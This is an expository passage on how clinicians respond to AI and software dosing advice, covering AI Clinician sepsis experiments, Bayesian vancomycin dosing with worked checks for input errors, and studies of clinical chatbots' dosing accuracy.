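An earlier experiment, reported in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023), used genuine recommendations from the AI Clinician. In it, 86 intensive care doctors each chose fluid and vasopressor doses for 16 patients described on a computer, the first four for practice. For some patients, the doctors saw only the clinical data. For others, they also saw either the doses that other doctors had given to similar patients, the AI's recommendation, or the recommendation with an explanation listing the five measurements that had most influenced how the AI classified the patient.

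The researchers compared the doses chosen for the same patient under these different conditions:

| Added information | Shift in fluid rate (ml an hour) | Shift in vasopressor dose (micrograms per kilogram per minute) |
|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 | 0.04 |
| AI recommendation | 90 | 0.05 |
| AI recommendation with explanation | 85 | 0.05 |

The shifts with the AI were statistically significant, but those with other doctors' doses were not. Adding an explanation did not measurably increase the effect of the AI's recommendation. Neither experience nor enthusiasm for AI clearly predicted how closely a doctor followed the AI. Doctors who rated the explanations as useful did not follow the explained advice more closely, so a hospital would learn little about how explanations affect prescribing by asking its doctors whether they found them helpful.

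The study measured how far advice shifted the doctors' doses, but it had no agreed right doses, so it cannot show whether the shifts were improvements. The doctors also gave no first answer for each patient, so nobody can calculate an individual's weight of advice. Some doctors said that the measurements listed in the explanation made little physiological sense, so a better explanation might have had more effect.

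It might not have made them better at telling good advice from bad, however. Nagendran and colleagues cite an experiment with non-clinicians in which adding an explanation made people follow advice more closely, whether the explanation was good or poor. They also cite a study of software for choosing psychiatric drugs, in which explanations did not stop deliberately bad recommendations from misleading clinicians.

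*Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues, 2023) found a similar gap between what clinicians felt and what they did. Twenty-four intensive care clinicians thought aloud as they used the AI Clinician on four cases, chosen because its advice differed from usual practice. Clinicians said the AI increased their confidence more when it listed the measurements behind its advice. But they chose its treatment about 42% of the time with or without an explanation, compared with 33% when they had not seen its recommendation.

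Half of the 24 accepted one part of a recommendation and changed or postponed another, for example by giving the fluid but waiting to see whether the patient needed the vasopressor. A count of accepted and rejected advice would not show this. Seven others ignored the AI throughout, though one said its advice had made them think harder about vasopressors without changing their decision.

### Poor advice in difficult cases

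Newer studies concentrate on complicated patients, for whom doctors most want help. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, first tested a newer AI system on the records of 6,928 patients. By a standard statistical estimate, its recommendations were better overall than the treating doctors' decisions. The advantage disappeared in some complex groups, such as patients with abnormal results in many organ systems. A doctor who came to trust the system on ordinary patients, and then trusted it equally on these, would be relying on it where it was less reliable.

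They then gave 228 American critical care physicians four to six difficult cases each. The physicians chose among 14 to 16 broad treatment plans that five experts had rated, such as "up to a litre of fluid and one vasopressor". Working alone, the physicians chose a top-rated plan 47.1% of the time. Their choices varied as much as the Imperial doctors' fluid rates, with an average of 7.7 different plans chosen for each patient.

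Physicians who saw a single recommended plan chose a top-rated one 56.3% of the time. They would have done so only 31.8% of the time if they had always followed the AI, so they did not accept its advice blindly. The fairer comparison is with the 47.1% they achieved alone, and that nine-point difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

Seeing a recommended plan raised the share of physicians who chose exactly that plan from 8.0% to 26.8%, and the increase was not significantly smaller when the advice was poor. The quality of the advice did affect how often physicians chose a plan one step away from it. They seemed to do so more often than unaided physicians when the advice was poor, and did so less often when it was good. Sivaraman and colleagues conclude that poor advice prompted some physicians to reconsider the patient and adapt the plan. One participant felt as if "someone else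 was watching over me judging my decision".

Adapting advice in this way is useful only if a good treatment lies close to the bad recommendation, as it often did in these cases. But if a program proposes ten times the right dose, a doctor who adjusts its advice only slightly will still order an overdose.

Other physicians saw a list of treatments to avoid. When the AI wrongly included a good treatment on the list, the share choosing a listed treatment fell from 15.5% to 4.1%. Lyell's students had similarly left out safe medicines after false alarms. The experts' ratings are also only opinions about what would help, since nobody can know how the patients would have fared.

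A smaller study suggests that information about the patient may encourage more checking than an explanation of the advice does. In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (Sivaraman, Mason and colleagues, 2026), 25 doctors training in intensive care thought aloud as they worked through four complex cases. For one patient, the software highlighted a history of heart valve disease, although her latest scan showed none. Four of the five doctors who saw this went back through her record to resolve the contradiction, and decided that she could tolerate more fluid. The eye-tracking study did not find this kind of search, but the smaller study did not establish that the search led to better treatment.

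### Obvious errors and no hurry

The Imperial researchers chose extreme errors partly because nobody can say exactly which doses of fluid are unsafe. Nagendran and colleagues accept that less extreme advice might have produced different results. A noradrenaline dose that is 50% too high could well be one that some doctors would choose themselves, and doctors would presumably stop it less often than 83% of the time.

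The setting also made errors easier to catch. Each doctor had one patient at a time, no time limit and no other work. The 19 doctors in the eye-tracking analysis took an average of 5.4 minutes per patient. The researchers had the doctors choose their own doses before seeing the advice, then asked each time whether they would stop the recommended dose. A busy doctor with a dose already on the screen may not choose one independently or consider whether to stop the one shown. Nobody asked Felicity's nurses directly whether they would stop the dalteparin.

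The simulation may have been harder than clinical practice in one respect. Intensive care doctors usually set a blood pressure target and let the nurse adjust the noradrenaline, so they were not used to prescribing an exact dose for the next hour. At a real bedside, they could also watch the patient's response on a monitor, which would soon show a dangerous rise in pressure because noradrenaline acts within minutes. Felicity, by contrast, received too much dalteparin for a weekend before anyone realised.

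None of these experiments followed doctors through months of using such software. The 2025 study took about an hour per doctor, and the advice came from a system they had never used and had some reason to distrust. In early 2026, ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *AI Clinician XP2* still listed a study of the AI Clinician running in real time in intensive care as "not yet enrolling".

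## Vancomycin software and doses that are unusual but right

Extreme doses of vancomycin, an antibiotic for serious infections such as MRSA, are sometimes right, whereas the researchers in the Imperial simulation made every extreme dose wrong. A minority of patients need two or three times the usual amount, and hospitals use dosing software partly to identify them. But a wrong number in a patient's record can lead the software to calculate an equally large dose, which looks the same on the screen as a correct one.

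Doctors measure exposure to vancomycin as the area under the curve (AUC), which is the average blood concentration multiplied by 24 hours. An average of 20 mg/L gives an AUC of 480 mg·h/L. *Impact of model-informed precision dosing in adults receiving vancomycin via continuous infusion* (Deschepper, 2026) gives the usual target as 400 to 600. The drug may fail below 400, and the risk of kidney injury rises at 600 or more.

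In *Awareness, use, attitudes, and implementation challenges of Bayesian dose prediction software*, a 2026 survey of 190 clinicians, 65% reported using this software, mainly for vancomycin. Most respondents were North American pharmacists in academic hospitals, so use elsewhere is probably lower.

### From population model to dose

The software is called Bayesian because it starts with an estimate based on other patients and revises it as evidence about this patient arrives. The first estimate comes from a population model, a set of equations that researchers have fitted to blood levels from many people. The model in Deschepper's trial drew on 2,554 patients, from premature babies to the elderly. It describes clearance (the volume of blood that the body clears of the drug each hour), volume of distribution (which determines how far a given dose raises the level), and how much patients vary.

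The software enters the patient's weight, age and creatinine (a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail) into these equations to get an expected clearance and volume. Once the laboratory has measured a vancomycin level, the software revises both estimates to fit the level, the time of the sample and the doses given so far. It then looks for a dose that will bring the AUC to the target. When levels are steady, the body removes as much drug each day as it receives, so

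daily dose = target AUC × clearance

Take a patient whose creatinine clearance, the estimate of kidney function used earlier for enoxaparin, is 60 ml per minute. Gary Matzke and colleagues published a simple equation for such patients in 1984:

vancomycin clearance = 0.689 × creatinine clearance + 3.66 (both in ml per minute)

This gives 45 ml per minute, or 2.7 litres an hour. For a target of 500, the patient needs 500 × 2.7 = 1,350 mg a day.

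Suppose the patient receives this dose as a continuous infusion. The level should settle at about 21 mg/L, but the laboratory reports 14, which on its own would mean a clearance of 4.0 litres an hour. The software does not adopt that figure outright, because the measurement has some error and 4.0 is unusual for such a patient. In a simplified version of the calculation,

updated clearance = (expected clearance)^(1 − w) × (clearance from the level)^w

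where w, the weight on the measured level, is larger when patients vary a lot and measurements are precise. If patients typically vary by 30% and measurements by 15%, w is 0.8. The updated clearance is then 3.7 litres an hour and the new dose about 1,850 mg a day. Real programs fit clearance and volume together over the whole dosing history, which few clinicians could do by hand.

### Working backwards from 4,500 mg

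Checking the result is much easier than repeating the calculation. If the software proposes 4,500 mg a day for this patient, the clinician can divide that by the target of 500 to get the implied clearance, 9 litres an hour, and then consider whether this patient could plausibly clear the drug that fast.

Some patients clear vancomycin at around 9 litres an hour. *Pharmacokinetics of Vancomycin in Healthy Korean Volunteers and Monte Carlo Simulations* cites a study by He and colleagues in which critically ill patients with very active kidneys cleared 9.7 litres an hour on average, and another in which patients with burns over 20–29% of the body cleared 8.9. Doctors call this high kidney function augmented renal clearance and usually define it as a creatinine clearance above 130 ml per minute. But 9 litres an hour is high even for this group. *A Systematic Review of Pharmacokinetic Models of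 Vancomycin in Adult Patients (2020-2024)* found two models of such patients, with typical clearances of 5.6 and 8.5 litres an hour.

*Association between Augmented Renal Clearance and Inadequate Vancomycin Pharmacokinetic/Pharmacodynamic Targets* reports augmented clearance in 88 of 414 Chinese adults, most often in men, people under 50 and those on a ventilator. *Altered Pharmacokinetics Parameters of Vancomycin in Patients with Hematological Malignancy* reports it in half of blood cancer patients with a fever and a low white cell count. An implied clearance of 9 is therefore believable in a 25-year-old with burns and a creatinine clearance of 180. In a patient whose creatinine clearance is 60, the same value means that either the dose or the estimate of kidney function is wrong.

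A mistake in either direction can harm the patient. If the patient really clears 2.7 litres an hour, 4,500 mg a day will produce an AUC of about 1,670, nearly three times the upper limit. If the patient really clears 9 litres an hour, 1,350 mg a day will produce an AUC of 150, leaving the infection largely untreated.

### Fast clearance or a wrong input

Suppose the patient is a 70-year-old man who weighs 74 kg and has a creatinine of 1.2 mg/dL. The standard Cockcroft–Gault formula, (140 − age) × weight ÷ (72 × creatinine), gives him a creatinine clearance of 60 mL/min. The table shows how each error, made alone, would change his dose under the simple equations above, assuming a volume of distribution of 50 litres.

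| What happened | Estimated clearance (litres an hour) | Proposed daily dose |
|---|---|---|
| All entries correct | 2.7 | 1,350 mg |
| Someone entered his weight in pounds (163) as kilograms | 5.7 | 2,800 mg |
| Someone entered his creatinine as 0.4 | 7.7 | 3,800 mg |
| The infusion stopped for 22 hours before the sample, but the record shows it running | 7.0 | 3,500 mg |

The clinician should first check whether the software has used a blood level yet. If it hasn't, the large dose can only come from the patient's details or the model, so she should reread the weight, age and creatinine. If it has, a surprisingly low level may be responsible, and she should find out whether the patient received every dose and when the nurse drew the blood.

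All these inputs can go wrong even in a closely monitored trial. In Deschepper's log of protocol deviations, one patient's dose was based on a weight of 80 kg when the patient weighed 97 kg, and another patient's level was not entered for three days. One infusion stopped for 22 hours, and nobody documented whether this was deliberate. In another case, a gap between doses in the software's record made it look as though the patient had gone without the drug for several hours. That seemed to explain a low level, and the software advised keeping the same dose. Two days later the level was still low, and staff raised the dose without ever finding out what had gone wrong.

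Blood samples can also give false results. In Deschepper's trial, a nurse apparently drew blood through a line that still contained vancomycin, and the falsely high level led to a dose change. Staff later removed the result from the calculation. But a strange result can be correct. Another patient, whose dose came from conventional monitoring, had a level of 80.6 mg/L a day after starting treatment, roughly three times the intended level, and the investigators judged that staff had drawn the sample correctly.

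Hospitals used to rely on the trough, the level just before the next dose, so staff had to draw the blood at the right moment, and they often failed. *A multicentric, randomised controlled clinical trial to study the impact of bedside* (De Cock, 2025), a trial of model-based dosing in critically ill children, reports an average of 1.7 mistimed samples per patient on conventional intermittent dosing. Bayesian software can use a sample from almost any time, but only if the recorded time is correct. If a nurse draws blood ten hours after a dose and the record says four, the drug seems to have disappeared two and a half times as fast as it did.

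A second sample can often settle the question. In a patient with a volume of distribution of 50 litres who is between doses, the level will fall by about 28% in six hours if clearance is 2.7 litres an hour and by about 66% if it is 9. This comparison does not use the recorded dose, so an error in charting the dose cannot distort it. It works only if the drug has already spread through the body and both sample times are accurate.

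An accurate creatinine result can also be misleading. Frail patients with little muscle produce little creatinine, so their kidneys seem to work better than they do. Creatinine also doesn't rise until a day or two after the kidneys begin to fail. Staff can measure kidney function more directly by collecting urine for several hours. Baptista, Roberts and colleagues (2014), in *Decreasing the time to achieve therapeutic vancomycin concentrations in critically ill patients*, based a dosing chart on an eight-hour urine collection.

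Even if every input is right, the model may not suit the patient. In He's study, patients with ordinary kidney function had an average creatinine clearance of 103 mL/min and an average vancomycin clearance of 6.5 litres an hour. Matzke's equation predicts only 4.5 litres an hour, so a starting dose based on it would have been about 30% too low. Measured levels that keep falling on the same side of the prediction are a sign of a poor fit. *Improved Vancomycin Target Attainment Following a Quasi-Experimental Change in Pharmacokinetic Model* (Hughes, Tong and Hughes, 2025) describes hospitals that changed their software's default model after the manufacturer's analyses suggested that another performed better. A ward pharmacist seeing one patient at a time would have had difficulty noticing that difference.

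### Does the software choose better doses?

Three randomised trials compared software with conventional dosing. Deschepper's trial included 155 adults outside intensive care in two Belgian hospitals. Clinical pharmacists ran the software after the first blood level and passed its dose to the doctor. De Cock's trial included 314 children, more than half of them newborns in intensive care. *Right dose, right now* (Roggeveen, Guo and colleagues, 2022) reports an Amsterdam trial of a program called AutoKinetics in 252 intensive care patients with sepsis. For 132 of them, the program showed doses for four antibiotics at the bedside, and the other 120 received standard doses.

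| Trial and drug | On target with software | On target with conventional dosing | Kidney injury, software against conventional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deschepper, vancomycin | 72.4% | 47.3% | 9.1% against 9.1% |
| De Cock, vancomycin | 71.8% | 53.9% | 12.4% against 16.9% (includes deaths) |
| Roggeveen and colleagues, vancomycin | 12 of 12 | 13 of 14 | 33.3% against 41.7% (all four drugs) |
| Roggeveen and colleagues, ciprofloxacin | 69% | 3% | |

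No trial found a statistically significant difference in kidney injury or deaths. Software clearly brought more patients to the target in the two Belgian trials, but nobody has shown that this made them healthier. Children dosed with the software received less vancomycin in total (325 against 412 mg/kg), which may matter for those at high risk of kidney damage. De Cock recommends the software for such children rather than for everyone.

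Part of the software's advantage in Deschepper's study came from the choice of target. Success meant an AUC of 400 to 600, but for many patients in the conventional group, doctors aimed for a steady level of 25–30 mg/L. Multiplied by 24, that is an AUC of 600 to 720, so a doctor could hit the target and still be counted as failing. Only 37% of those patients reached 400 to 600. Where doctors aimed for 20–25 mg/L, an AUC of 480 to 600, 61% of patients reached the range, compared with 68% of similar patients in the software group. Chance could explain that difference. A hospital might have gained much of the benefit by changing the target on its paper protocol.

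The trials also used population models to estimate the AUCs by which they measured success. This gives some advantage to software that chooses doses using a similar model. Both Belgian trials repeated the analysis with half the usual weight on the model, and the results barely changed, so this advantage probably isn't the main explanation.

Before-and-after studies have found larger falls in kidney injury, but they are less reliable. In *Model-informed AUC-guided dosing for parenteral vancomycin in critically ill patients* (2026), kidney injury fell from 27.8% with trough-based dosing to 14.0% with the software, but the earlier patients had more often received other drugs that can damage the kidneys, including aminoglycosides and anti-inflammatories. *Navigating Vancomycin and Acute Kidney Injury*, a 2025 comparison of AUC-guided and trough-guided dosing, found a fall that was not significant.

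Systematic reviews have not yet answered this question. *Computerized clinical decision support systems for therapeutic drug monitoring and dosing* (Nieuwlaat, Connolly and colleagues, 2011) reviewed randomised trials, but its search ended in January 2010, before any of the three trials above. *Clinical Use of Bayesian Model-Informed Precision Dosing in Routine Practice* (Alghamdi, 2026) searched up to February 2026 and found 15 studies, 11 of them on vancomycin. Their designs differed so much that Alghamdi did not formally assess their risk of bias.

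Software has also done well with other drugs whose effects staff can measure. *Software-guided versus nurse-directed blood glucose control in critically ill patients* (Dubois, Van Herpe and colleagues, 2017) reported a trial of 1,550 intensive care patients. Blood sugar was in the target range 67.0% of the time when software guided the insulin dose and 47.1% when nurses chose it. Dangerously low blood sugar was no more common with the software. Staff using the software also tested blood more often, every 2.3 hours instead of every 3, which may account for some of the improvement. With oral anticoagulants, *Effects of computer-assisted oral anticoagulant therapy* found only that dosing algorithms matched physicians.

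### How often clinicians change the dose

Clinicians who use dosing software at the bedside rarely override it:

| Software | Advice overridden |
|---|---|
| AutoKinetics, antibiotics | Under 2% |
| Space GlucoseControl, insulin | 59 of 3,285 (1.8%) |
| STAR-Liège, insulin | 23 of 194 (12%) |
| Heparin algorithm for heart procedures | 1.2% of single doses, 3.8% of infusions |

The AutoKinetics figure is striking because some of the recommended doses were far from the usual ones. The median ciprofloxacin dose was 2,600 mg a day with the software and 1,000 mg without it. If doctors had insisted on the familiar dose, nearly all their patients would have fallen short of the target, as happened in the conventional group. But doctors had to type each order themselves, so some may have changed a dose without formally rejecting the recommendation.

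The same low rate looks less reassuring for two of the other antibiotics, meropenem and ceftriaxone. Roggeveen and colleagues found afterwards that their models predicted levels of both drugs poorly, which risked underdosing meropenem and overdosing ceftriaxone. The doctors missed the error, but they could hardly have noticed it even with more knowledge of the drugs, because the laboratory froze those samples and measured them up to a year later.

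Nurses who overrode insulin software mostly lowered the dose. In *Glucose control in intensive care*, 54 of the 59 changes were reductions, and the reasons included feeling uneasy about the proposed rate. One example was giving 5 units an hour instead of 15. In *Second pilot trials of the STAR-Liege protocol for tight glycemic control*, 15 of 23 changes were reductions. This caution makes sense because low blood sugar can harm a patient quickly, but it is unclear whether the changes helped the patients.

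*Evaluation of an adaptive, rule-based dosing algorithm to maintain therapeutic anticoagulation* found similar compliance with dosing advice for heparin, a drug that prevents clotting. Staff followed nearly all the advice and reached the anticoagulation goal in 17.6 minutes on average, compared with 33.3 minutes for earlier patients.

Pharmacists behaved very differently when they had to work out a vancomycin dose before seeing the software's answer, and usually kept their own dose when the two differed. Liu, Barreto and colleagues (2023), in *Discrepancy between perceptions and acceptance of clinical decision support Systems*, interviewed 13 pharmacists at the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital, about eight intensive care cases each. The pharmacists' dose differed from the software's in 88 of 104 judgements, and they kept their own in 69 of those 88, although most had said such a tool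 would improve their decisions.

Some of the pharmacists' reasons were good. They wanted to know which facts had led to the dose, and pointed out that a single creatinine result could miss a trend. One wanted a higher dose because the infection was in a knee joint, which the drug has difficulty reaching. Others just trusted themselves more ("I like my dosing better"). The study had no agreed right answers, so we can't tell whether the pharmacists' doses were better or worse for these patients than the software's. They suggested a higher dose than the software in 48 cases and a lower one in 40, so general caution about overdoses does not explain the disagreement.

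The contrast with AutoKinetics is probably due largely to the setting. The pharmacists were specialists who had just committed to an answer about an invented patient, and the software was new to them. The Amsterdam doctors were regularly trained in using their software and did not have to work out a dose first. Neither study included deliberately wrong doses, so neither can show how well clinicians distinguish an unusual but correct dose from a wrong one.

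### The cost of rejecting unusual doses

The pharmacists in Liu's study who did change their minds did so mainly because the software's dose was already close to their own. Accepting the software's dose only when it is close to one's own loses most of the benefit of individual dosing. For an average patient, the software and a standard chart will give similar doses, so accepting the advice changes little. The patients with most to gain are those who need doses that look wrong. In He's study, patients with augmented clearance averaged an AUC of only 233 on a common dose of 30 mg/kg a day, well short of 400.

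Several pharmacists said they would split the difference between their dose and the software's. For the patient with proposals of 1,350 and 4,500 mg, that means about 2,925 mg, which is wrong for either of his possible clearance rates, even though it feels prudent. If he clears 2.7 litres an hour, his AUC will be about 1,080, a serious overdose, and if he clears 9, it will be 325, which is too low.

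Upper limits have a similar drawback. *Pharmacist and Physician Collaborative Practice Model Improves Vancomycin Dosing* describes a Colorado hospital that capped starting doses at 4,500 mg a day for safety, although other hospitals had reported giving up to 6,000 mg. Such a cap protects patients whose records contain a gross error, but the few who need more get too little until someone measures their vancomycin level.

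A clinician who only changes how readily she objects to a high dose will reduce overdoses at the expense of more underdoses, or the reverse. To reduce both, she needs better information about the patient, and with vancomycin she can often get it before much harm is done. A daily total of 4,500 mg would normally be given as 1,500 mg every eight hours. For a 75 kg patient, 1,500 mg is an ordinary single dose, and the danger is in repeating it so soon. She can usually give the first dose, so that treatment isn't delayed, and measure how fast the vancomycin level falls before giving the second.

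## Chatbots that answer dosing questions

A clinician who doubts the dose proposed by a vancomycin program can divide it by the target to find the clearance the program used. A chatbot's answer seldom lets her recover the assumptions behind a dose in this way. She types a question in ordinary English and gets a paragraph containing a dose, some reasons and often a list of references. The paragraph reads like a note from a well-informed colleague, whether or not the dose is right.

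Many American doctors now use chatbots to look things up. UW–Madison School of Pharmacy's *UW Researchers Flag Errors in Popular AI Clinical Tool* (2026) reports a claim by the company behind OpenEvidence, a chatbot that answers clinicians' questions from the medical literature, that almost two-thirds of US physicians actively use it. EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* cites a March 2026 report from Doximity, which sells a rival chatbot, in which 74% of physicians used AI daily. Both figures cover every kind of use, including note-taking and paperwork, so the number of doctors who ask chatbots for doses is probably lower.

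### A question instead of a form

A weight-based calculator can't run without a weight, but a chatbot will usually answer even when relevant information is missing. Suppose a doctor asks for the treatment dose of enoxaparin for an 80 kg adult with a clot, and the chatbot replies "80 mg every 12 hours". That correctly answers her question, but if her patient has severe kidney failure, it is twice the right daily dose. A good chatbot would mention kidney function or ask about it, but if it doesn't, the doctor has to remember to consider it herself.

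Patients face the same difficulty. Nobody can tell a person whether they can take another dose without knowing what they have already taken and when. *Can I Take Another Dose?* (2026) is a benchmark of chatbot answers to such questions about over-the-counter medicines.

Connecting the chatbot to the patient's record should help. Seugling (2026) reports in *Your errors and the chatbot's errors stack up* that in December 2026 OpenEvidence began offering US practices a free version that can draw on the chart, but he notes that the announcement gave no data on accuracy. A model with access to the facts may still not use them. *RxEval* (2026) tested 16 language models on recommending medicines and describes two recurring faults in GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3.1-Pro, both strong models early that year. They overlooked facts stated in the case, such as an allergy or a current medicine, and they failed to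 infer from laboratory values that a patient's kidneys were impaired, so they did not adjust the prescription. The second fault is the same as the enoxaparin error, except that here the software had the kidney result. These examples were selected, so they don't show how often such errors occur.

Wording also matters, though perhaps less than people fear. Chatbot answers involve some randomness, so two doctors who type the same question may get different replies, whereas a formula always returns the same dose for the same inputs. *Patient Register Does Not Alter Clinical AI Diagnosis* (2026) put each version of each case to the models three times to measure this random variation. The patient's way of speaking did not alter the diagnoses of the leading models, which included GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2.

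A mistaken belief in a question can reduce a chatbot's accuracy more than an unusual style does. *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations* describes simulated consultations in which patients suggested a wrong diagnosis to six older models. Accuracy fell by 7 to 9 percentage points for GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and by 39 points for ChatGPT-3.5-Turbo. When the models answered incorrectly, they chose the patient's wrong diagnosis 47% to 81% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance.

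Both studies concern diagnosis, but a question about dosing can also suggest an answer. Asking "Is 80 mg twice a day right for this patient?" instead of "What dose should this patient have?" gives the chatbot a proposed answer. The patient's suggestion had less influence on the more capable of the older models, so it may have even less on the newest.

### Checking an answer against one's own knowledge

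Doctors check what chatbots tell them. Kerman, Siden and colleagues (2026), in *I Double Checked It with My Own Knowledge*, interviewed American generalist physicians who had just used ChatGPT-4 on three mock cases. As the title indicates, the most natural check available to them was to compare the chatbot's answers with what they already knew.

Memory is a good check on a chatbot's answer when the doctor knows the dose, but doctors mostly look up doses they don't know. In *A Faster Way for Oncologists to Look Up Drug Dosing with AI* (2026), Doximity markets its chatbot to cancer specialists who are trying, in the middle of an appointment, to remember the cumulative limit for doxorubicin, a chemotherapy drug that can damage the heart. A specialist who has forgotten the limit may still notice a tenfold error in the chatbot's answer, but probably not a 30% error.

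The reasons and references that come with a chatbot's dose fill this gap, but they can fill it badly. An order screen that defaults to 15,000 units doesn't explain the dose. Felicity's nurses had to find their own explanations, with some help from the doctor's note about haematology. A chatbot can supply an explanation along with the dose.

### The Wisconsin study of OpenEvidence

Jessica Bergsbaken, a pharmacist who teaches at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, and colleagues asked OpenEvidence specific questions about drug treatment and reviewed earlier research on the tool. They published the results in the *Journal of the American College of Clinical Pharmacy* in 2026. OpenEvidence made mistakes in its dosing recommendations for a heart medicine, suggesting a dose that the UW–Madison School of Pharmacy calls dangerously high. When asked about managing a miscarriage, it summarised research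 that did not apply.

A clinician could catch the first mistake by comparing the dose with the drug's label, which takes a minute or two. The second is harder to catch because the tool misapplied real sources. A search can expose the invented references that people worry about, but a doctor who clicks on one of these will find a real paper on roughly the right subject, and will learn that it doesn't fit her patient only if she reads it. Like Levitt's barcode scan, confirming that the paper exists doesn't show that the dose is right.

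WHSLA's *Article of Interest* (2026), a notice from a Wisconsin association of health librarians, notes that earlier research largely overlooked this kind of inaccuracy. A test that marks only the final recommendation will miss it, because a chatbot can give the right dose while misdescribing the study behind it. The doctor may then rely on that wrong description when treating her next patient.

The study is good evidence that a widely used clinical chatbot can give a dangerous dose. Its questions were chosen to probe the tool, so they can't show how often this happens in ordinary use, and companies change their products frequently. Bergsbaken advises clinicians to use such tools with other resources, not to give them up.

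### Doximity's comparison

In October 2026 Doximity released research in which its new dose verification tool outperformed general-purpose AI models. Hughes (2026) reports in *Popular AI models get medication doses wrong, some dangerously* that the company described those models as rife with errors, some dangerous. Hughes also calls the release Doximity's latest attempt to stand out as the large AI companies move into healthcare.

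Doximity has a clear commercial interest, because a hospital that believes general chatbots get doses dangerously wrong has an obvious reason to buy a product that checks them. Eleven days later, Landi (2026) reported in *Doximity expands clinical AI footprint to more than 190 health systems* that the number of organisations buying the company's AI products had risen from 165 to more than 190 in a quarter. Doximity had made reliability a large part of its sales case by launching the DoseCheck tool and partnering with the publisher of UpToDate, a reference work that many doctors use.

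The claim may still be true, since a program built to check doses might well beat a general chatbot at that task. But a company that tests its own product can choose the questions, the rivals and the definition of a dangerous error, and any of these choices can determine the ranking. Outsiders therefore have reason to repeat the comparison, but the company's result is a poor basis for estimating how often a general chatbot will give a wrong dose.

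Independent comparisons of specialised and general tools disagree. Researchers at NYU Langone, a New York hospital system, compared OpenEvidence and UpToDate's AI with GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, and found that the general models did better. EMARKETER cautions that general models train on huge public datasets that include medical exams, and that OpenAI created one of the tests, HealthBench. Doximity's chatbot came first in another independent study, NOHARM, as Fortune (2026) reported in July. Daniel Nadler, the head of OpenEvidence, disputed Doximity's score and objected to requesting a "re-test" for an AI with a perfect memory. Both studies tested medical advice in general, so neither shows which tool is best at answering dosing questions.

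### Independent tests of accuracy

In the NOHARM study, researchers from Stanford, Harvard's hospitals and the University of California, San Francisco, compared AI answers to 100 clinical cases with the judgements of 29 physicians. *Millions Ask Chatbots About Their Health. Too Many Answers Could Hurt Them* (Klaus and MacCarthy, 2026) reports that the share of answers with the potential to cause severe harm ranged from 8.9% for GPT-5.5 to 24.5% for Llama 4 Maverick. These are rates of potential harm from advice before any clinician has had a chance to reject it, not rates of wrong doses.

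According to Fortune, 76.6% of the harmful errors were things the AI had left out. A clinician who reads the answer carefully can compare a wrong number with the plausible dose range, but she will notice that the kidney test or the follow-up blood level is missing only if she already expected to see it.

One study, *Don't stop the heart*, directly examined how well large language models dose potassium. Hospitals routinely replace patients' potassium, but even a small dosing error can cause a fatal disturbance of the heart's rhythm. An earlier benchmark required AI agents to apply a single dosing rule, which is much simpler than deciding what a sick patient needs.

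Giving a model the dosing guideline would remove only the errors caused by lacking the rules. The model would still have to apply the rules to the patient, and GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3.1-Pro made mistakes at this step with the kidney results in *RxEval*.

*The Clinician's Veto* (LaRocco, Tan and colleagues, 2026), a paper on AI that prescribes by itself, notes that language models also tend to be overconfident. If a model expressed high confidence in every answer, its stated confidence would have a sensitivity (d′) of zero. It would not help a doctor tell right answers from wrong ones, but she might still drop a doubt because of it.

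For newer models, expressing less confidence in wrong answers matters as much as giving fewer of them. If a chatbot gets 98 of 100 doses right but sounds equally sure of all 100, its user has little help in finding the two wrong doses and will have seen very few errors to keep her alert.

### Doctors given wrong advice on purpose

Tests of a chatbot's accuracy don't measure how its errors affect the doctors who use it. Ihsan Qazi and colleagues studied this in a randomised trial in Pakistan, though the task was diagnosis rather than dosing. All 44 physicians had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its answers. Each worked through six written cases and could consult ChatGPT (GPT-4o). One group had accurate suggestions throughout. For the other group, the researchers planted errors in the suggestions for three cases.

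*When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis* (Bihorac, 2026) describes the case of a 55-year-old woman with drooping eyelids, trouble swallowing and weakness that grew worse during the day. Her blood contained antibodies associated with myasthenia gravis, a treatable disease of the junction between nerve and muscle. The AI suggested amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a fatal disease of the nerves, and cited an electrical test of her muscles that was not in the case. The paper also reports that physicians with access to flawed advice averaged 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those with accurate advice.

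The gap of 11.6 percentage points is an average over all six cases, three of which had no planted errors. If performance on those three was unharmed, the gap in the other three was about 23 points. It was presumably larger still for physicians who read the bad suggestions, because consulting ChatGPT was optional and, according to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of participants did so.

The trial had no group working without a chatbot, so it can't show whether flawed advice left physicians worse off than no advice. Some of the difference between the groups may come from help the second group didn't get rather than harm from the flawed advice. As Bihorac notes, everyone took the course, so the trial also can't show how much the training helped.

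A larger American study did measure clinicians' accuracy without AI, though it tested a prediction model, not a chatbot. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues asked 457 clinicians to assess cases of acute respiratory failure. Diagnostic accuracy fell 11.3 percentage points below the unaided level when clinicians saw systematically biased predictions. Showing them which parts of the chest X-ray the model had used did little to restore their accuracy.

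It is hard to know how much of this carries over to dosing. Doctors can look up a dose in a formulary within a minute, while no book lists the right diagnosis for a particular patient. But the details of a case can show that a diagnosis is wrong. The antibodies in the Pakistani case pointed away from the AI's suggestion, and a physician who reread the case could find that the muscle test was missing. With an unfamiliar drug, a reader can't tell that a dose is wrong without knowing the usual range. Even looking it up may not be enough, since Lyell's students often followed a false alarm after opening the right page.

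A more direct test would repeat the Imperial experiment with a chatbot that gives fluent reasons for each dose and makes moderate errors instead of extreme ones.

### When the software catches the error

The language models behind chatbots may also prevent medication errors, but the evidence so far comes mostly from simpler tasks than choosing a dose. Researchers at Stanford built a language model called MEDIC for pharmacies, where staff turn a doctor's prescription into directions for the patient. MEDIC translated prescriptions significantly more accurately than existing systems and broader language models, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business.

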